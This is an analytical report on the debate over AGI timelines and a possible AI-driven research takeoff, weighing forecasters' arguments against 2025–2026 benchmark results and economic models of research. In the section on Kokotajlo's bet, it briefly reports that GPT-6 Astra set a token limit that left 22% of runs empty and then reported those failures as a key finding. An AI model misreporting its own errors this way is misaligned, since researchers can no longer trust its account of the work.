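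Patel replied that recent abilities had required little extra computing power. Turning a trained language model into a chatbot took about 1% more, and reasoning had also needed only a small fraction of the total. He suggested that long computer tasks might be similar. Besiroglu answered that reasoning seemed to need so little only because developers had already spent years building what it depended on, including huge datasets and models efficient enough to run at length. In 2015, he said, reasoning would have seemed an insurmountable problem. He expected agency to look simple in hindsight too, perhaps in three to five years.

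Both accounts fit the history of how AI models learned to reason. They differ on whether the groundwork for agents was already in place in 2025. Progress since then has been fast enough to suggest that much of it was.

### Learning unfamiliar tasks

Transfer learning means using what was learned on some tasks to master a different one. Cotra observed that evolution shaped human brains for life on the savannah, and the same brains can run companies. Neither she nor Erdil expected AI to get much better at transfer learning within a few years. This was one of Erdil's main reasons for thinking that AI wouldn't soon transform the economy.

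Cotra thought that developers could work around the weakness by training models directly on the work they wanted done. She compared the resulting AI to a grizzly bear, which has an instinct for catching salmon. The AI could be superb at engineering and still have awkward gaps elsewhere. Kokotajlo agreed but expected the gaps to cause less delay.

Another participant described to Erdil a hypothetical demonstration in which an AI trained on platform games, visual novels and similar games became decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of practice. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would probably move him substantially towards that person's shorter forecast. In 2025, Besiroglu described a similar test to Patel, in which an AI would have to finish an arbitrary new game from the online shop Steam that had no tutorials and no earlier versions discussed on the internet.

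In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar game-like environments, and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its predecessor had scored 7.8%, though OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run, which may account for some of the improvement. Astra's results are strong evidence that AI can now learn new rules quickly, at least in small environments.

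The other result, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, comes from tests on *Slay the Spire*, a commercial card-based strategy game, and its 2026 sequel. In six months, leading models went from struggling with the original to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. At the sequel's hardest setting, Astra won 35% of runs, while top human players win about 95%.

A sequel to a well-known game doesn't meet Besiroglu's conditions, and neither game demands fast reactions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, AI still couldn't playtest a real-time game in July 2026. AI therefore hasn't passed his test yet, though it looks much closer than it did in 2025.

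### How much delay to expect

Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil applied it by multiplying his time estimates, so longer estimates were extended more. In 2023, he forecast a one-in-three chance that automating remote work would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175.

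Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. He argued that the law applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, because people overlook what can go wrong when they do this. A trend already includes past delays, he said, and nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for surprises. He did double the length of his fastest scenario, from two years to four, because he had reached it by imagining steps.

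His argument holds only if the trend measures what he is forecasting. A trend in test scores reflects the delays in raising those scores, but not any delay between a high score and an AI that can replace a worker.

Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario to find out which evidence would change the participants' minds. It was a thought experiment that ran about a year ahead of his median forecast, which put AGI in 2027. For each stage, participants then estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events had reached that stage on schedule.

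| Stage | Date in scenario | Event | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Late 2023 | Starting point | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A larger model can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Q3 2024 | It becomes a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Early 2025 | A better model plays some games decently at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | Q3 2025 | Millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
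| 5 | Early 2026 | AI does nearly all the research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Q3 2026 | Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's estimate stays low until stage 5, then rises from 30% to 95%, because he assumed that an AI able to do nearly all of a laboratory's work would already be AGI. If the AI could do only the research and not the laboratory's other jobs, his estimate would have been far below 95% and might have stayed at 30%.

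In 2026 Kokotajlo thought the world was between stages 3 and 4. Erdil thought progress had been at roughly the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023, which was fast but not fast enough to justify 30%. Kokotajlo also accepted a suggestion that the scenario looked about right with every interval multiplied by 1.7. On that account, stage 2 arrived in the second quarter of 2025 and stage 3 in the fourth, each nine months late. A fixed delay fits those two dates at least as well as a multiplier, so they don't settle the argument over Hofstadter's law. Stage 6 would arrive in mid-2027 with a fixed delay and in mid-2028 with the multiplier.

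Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code, also proposed a bet on when AI could replace the engineers he would need to build and run his machine-learning experiments. He would still design the experiments and interpret the results. By his account, he thought AI could probably replace the engineers within four years, and Erdil thought it probably couldn't within 15.

About one of the four years remains. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) on practical tasks and judged GPT-6 Astra a fully capable AI engineer. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Kokotajlo would be interpreting the results himself and might catch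 such a mistake. His forecast looks likely to come true long before 15 years have passed, even if it takes more than four.

### Long tasks and paid work

Patel's main evidence in 2025 was METR's finding that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. He reasoned that by 2030 AI could be doing tasks that take people a month or a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At the current pace, the horizon would pass a working month in the autumn of 2027.

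Erdil objected that METR's tasks have to be compact and self-contained, with a clear measure of success. One task is to get the lowest possible error from a given model on a given dataset. Real researchers work in large codebases with vague instructions. He said a person who did well on METR's tasks would probably be a good researcher, but an AI could do well while lacking abilities that every person has.

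The Remote Labor Index avoids much of this problem by using 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and has up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

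The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety. Some of that rise came from allowing more time and money for each project and adding a second agent to criticise the first one's work. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

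This is the most direct evidence against a slow forecast, since the projects depend heavily on vision and on using unfamiliar software. But Fable 5.2 still falls short on most of them, and the format leaves out work that depends on colleagues or on instructions that change daily. To fully automate remote work, AI would have to succeed at nearly all of it.

The index also casts doubt on time horizons as a general measure. In the July results, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, and if anything did slightly better, so other factors seem to decide whether an agent succeeds at freelance work. This supports Erdil's suspicion of METR's tasks, but it also fits poorly with Besiroglu's earlier claim that coherence over long periods was among the main missing abilities.

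To test models on something closer to an ordinary job, Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt without human help. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stressed that this is still failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work.

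*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a second round in November included newer models, and again none met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

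Those weaknesses don't fit Moravec's paradox very well. Research judgement is a recent human skill that varies enormously between people, so by Erdil's rule AI should have gained it early. But he named a shortage of good training data as the main obstacle in research, which may explain the lag better than evolution does. If so, the delay depends on how quickly developers can create such data, and that could take much less time than matching hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.

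## Could AI research be automated first and make progress much faster?

AI could lose these weaknesses quickly if it took over the work of improving AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect this, which is the main reason their dates are so much earlier than Erdil's.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the programming in AI research as well as a company's best engineer but 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 copies for each of its human researchers. People still decide which experiments to run at this stage. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which also makes those decisions and matches the best person at them. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any person at AI research. The fourth is artificial superintelligence,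 which is vastly better than any person at every cognitive task.

For each step, they guessed how long people would need without AI's help or any additional chips. They also guessed how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress, which means getting more capable AI from the same computing power.

| Milestone | Date in *AI 2027* | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Human time to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
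| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

The speed-up grows during each step, so a rough estimate uses the geometric mean of its starting and ending values. By this estimate, 4 years of human work take about 4 months, 19 years take 3 months and 95 years take 7 weeks. In simulations that include the forecasters' uncertainty, the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year. But the simulations' 80% range for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the story's dates are far more precise than the forecast they are based on.

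The factor of 5 is much smaller than the speed-up in coding alone, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 100, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and work out what to try next. They multiplied guesses for several gains, such as wasting less computing power, and got 5.8. The same method gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which they thought was too high, so they relied on surveys that pointed to about 25. Since they didn't trust the method for researchers, it only weakly supports their figure for coders. Kokotajlo has also become more cautious since the 2023 dialogue with Cotra and colleagues, where he guessed that AI engineers thinking at ten times human speed would make algorithmic progress at OpenAI about ten times faster.

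These factors apply only to algorithmic progress, which the forecasters estimate is about half of AI progress. The other half comes from training with more computing power and would continue at its usual pace. Kokotajlo told Patel (2025) that a fivefold speed-up in algorithmic progress would make overall progress about 2.5 times faster.

### Is research easier to automate than other work?

Erdil thinks this story, like METR's tasks, leaves out much of what makes a real researcher's job messy, so he expects AI research to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. If he is right, AI will already be able to do most other remote jobs by the time it can do research, and a feedback loop that starts then can't bring full automation forward by much.

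Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research takes a broad set of abilities. They still expect it to be automated early because AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate their own work, can easily collect data on it, and need almost no physical labour for it. AI's early success at coding supports their view, though its poor research judgement in Epoch AI's recent tests supports Erdil's.

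Another objection comes from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only parts of it get faster. If a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research overall can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments and so learn more from each one. They asked eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of theirs, to compare a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best with one staffed by people as good as its median. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster at the first company.

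This is a good reply to Amdahl's law, but the later speed-ups require judgement to keep improving far beyond the human range. The two forecasters assume that choosing experiments better could eventually bring at least a thousandfold gain over the best people. Their main argument is that the best researchers show no sign of approaching a limit, which is weak evidence for such a large gain.

### Does each improvement make the next one come faster?

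If AI takes over AI research, better software would let a company run more and smarter AI researchers, which would improve the software again. Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort. Past discoveries make researchers more productive, but they also use up the easiest ideas.

Forecasters summarise the balance with *r*, the number of times the value of AI's research work doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, cumulative effort *E* grows at a rate proportional to *Eʳ*, and each doubling of AI's output takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

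| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 months |

Besiroglu told Patel that he and his colleagues had estimated these returns for several kinds of software, including computer vision, language models, and programs that solve logic and optimisation problems. Even if progress depended only on research effort, the estimates didn't show whether it would accelerate or merely stay exponential, so *r* could be above or below 1.

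Kokotajlo and Lifland use a median of about 4 for *r*, while Tom Davidson's estimate fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure rests on a guess that people would need 10 years of research to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and 5 more to build a superhuman one. Total research effort would then grow by 0.6 of a doubling while AI's contribution grew fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about 4. If the last stretch took 10 years instead of 5, *r* would be only 2.3, and people working without AI would need 60 years for the next step instead of 19. With AI's help, that step would take about nine months instead of three.

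They also argue that the usual estimates of *r* are too low. These estimates mostly measure how much less computing power a newer algorithm needs to match an older one, but new algorithms can also do things that older ones couldn't do with any amount of computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. In its model, a 1% improvement in technology increases the research AI can do per unit of computing power by *η*% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by *μ*%. By design, the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider a central problem.

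### More researchers with the same chips

Besiroglu sees several signs that algorithmic progress depends on computing power. Ordinary software has improved at about the same rate as hardware, and AI algorithms began to improve faster around the time developers began scaling up computing power faster. New methods tend to come from companies with many chips, not from universities. Several of the most important ones, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), were ways of using more computing power well. Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far fewer chips. Erdil replied that a company can also lack good researchers or waste its chips.

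Economists describe such complementary inputs with a CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution). With equal weights on research labour *L* and computing power *K*, output is

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*LK*). When σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can raise output. The table shows how much output rises when labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

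| Rise in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 900-fold | 2.0 | 30 | 240 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could only double output, while at 2 they could produce something like the takeoff in *AI 2027*. But doubling labour gives almost the same result in all three columns, so small gains from today's AI tools are very weak evidence about the elasticity.

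The 900-fold case comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster, and concluded that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the researchers' estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5, which Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled to get a figure for algorithms alone. A 5- to 10-fold gain corresponds to an elasticity of roughly 0.72 to 0.83 in the equal-weights formula. At those elasticities, no amount of extra labour could raise output more than about 6- to 30-fold. So the later speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 are possible only if AI's better judgement makes each experiment far more valuable.

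### Working with a thirtieth of the chips

Kokotajlo's other survey evidence suggests that substitution is easier. Patel described a poll in which AI researchers said they would make a third as much progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. He then said that a tenth of the computing power would reduce progress by only a third.

Neither version matches the original. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because researchers at leading companies probably depend more on computing power. They then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power, a case that nobody in the poll had estimated.

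The forecasters needed that figure because a researcher working 30 times faster has only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. Thirty times 22% gives a speed-up of about 7. They then multiplied by 3 for having more researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, and roughly halved the result because identical copies would share blind spots. This gave 26, close to the 24 they calculated from the five interviews. But the second calculation left out the penalty for blind spots, which would cut the 24 to about 12.

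Erdil's more basic objection was that one person who loses most of their chips can still use discoveries made by people who have plenty, and nobody has ever cut the whole industry's computing power to see what happens. Besiroglu said some AI companies give their training teams different amounts of computing power and staff, and he called on them to publish the results. He thought even those results might not settle much, because companies rarely increase one input far more than the other.

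Patel argued that research needs experiments, not computing power as such. Besiroglu estimated that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become perhaps 100 times cheaper. If AI keeps improving software, researchers can run more experiments on the same chips, so in effect *K* grows along with *L*. But Erdil believes that most of the important software advances work only at large scale. If researchers must test ideas on models close to the largest in use, reducing the computing power needed for small experiments won't help them much.

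In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing demands of experiments at the largest scale, the elasticity fell to about zero, which would mean that 100 times as much labour alone adds nothing. The data on wages and research computing are too limited to show which model is right.

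The way AI companies hire suggests that good judgement is scarcer than labour in general. They pay their best researchers enormous sums, which would make little sense if extra skill added nothing. But they don't hire every mathematician they can find, and Patel had heard that only 20 to 30 people work on the core pre-training team at a leading company. If judgement is scarcer, AI would speed up research greatly only once its own judgement was excellent. That fits *AI 2027*'s emphasis on judgement, but it could also delay the takeoff.

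### Erdil's 10% and the economy he expects

In April 2025, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity within the next decade at 10%. He defined it as algorithmic progress becoming ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the world's stock of AI computing power no more than doubles. In *AI 2027*, the speed-up passes tenfold between March and August 2027.

He called his objections "not very strong" and thought the singularity would be about 50% likely if they all failed. His overall estimate of 10% therefore implies about an 80% chance that at least one of them holds, which is a lot of confidence in arguments he considered weak. Still, his estimate was not unusually low. In a pilot survey reported by METR (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute, which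 combines chips and software, would triple by 2029.

Erdil and Besiroglu also expect explosive growth, but from automation across the economy. Besiroglu said that calling it an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", since farming, transport, law and finance all changed at once. In their account, the extra output from this automation pays for more chips, power stations and factories, and widespread use supplies data that AIs doing research inside a data centre couldn't generate. AI progress accelerates because all of its inputs grow together. This acceleration can't make full automation of remote work arrive much sooner, because most of that work has to be automated before it begins.

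Kokotajlo expects AI research to speed up dramatically while most of the economy still looks normal, whereas Erdil expects large changes in employment and output to come first. In 2023 Kokotajlo forecast superintelligence within a year of AGI, and an economy of robots building more robots within another three years. *AI 2027* has a faster timeline, in which rapid industrial growth begins in 2028, straight after the takeoff, as Lifland told AXRP.

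### Faster tasks and faster progress

AI already does a good deal of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models. These figures cover only tasks that staff chose to hand over, and completing half of them doesn't make research twice as fast.

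The AI Futures Project tracks coding uplift instead. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at AI companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo forecast a date six months before that, partly because the trend speeds up in the group's full model as AI automates more coding.

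The evidence for the twofold figure varies widely. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Surveys of Anthropic's staff found an uplift of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. Some of that rise may come from a change in method, because the first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean.

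Even an accurate estimate of uplift would measure how much faster people work with AI, not how much more valuable their work is. As METR (2026) explained when introducing a survey of technical workers, a researcher can build an interactive dashboard much faster with AI, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

The best evidence about overall progress is METR's November estimate for Anthropic, from which Lifland and his colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under the equal-weights formula, that speed-up requires research labour to rise 2.6-fold at an elasticity of 2, 2.9-fold at 1 or 5.7-fold at 0.5. All three are above Kokotajlo's August figure for coding, so either the uplift has grown quickly since then, METR's estimate is too high, or the formula gives labour too little weight. The estimate also isn't a test of a software-only singularity, because AI companies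 have been adding chips all along.

In August the AI Futures Project also corrected an omission in its model that had made takeoff too fast. A better algorithm helps only after a company has trained a new model with it, and the group had ignored the time this takes. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives a month after the superintelligent AI researcher, which leaves very little time for training. The model now simulates the leading company's training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that other delays would make the takeoff last at least six months. But Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, because AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Erdil thinks these inputs have to grow before AI progress can accelerate.
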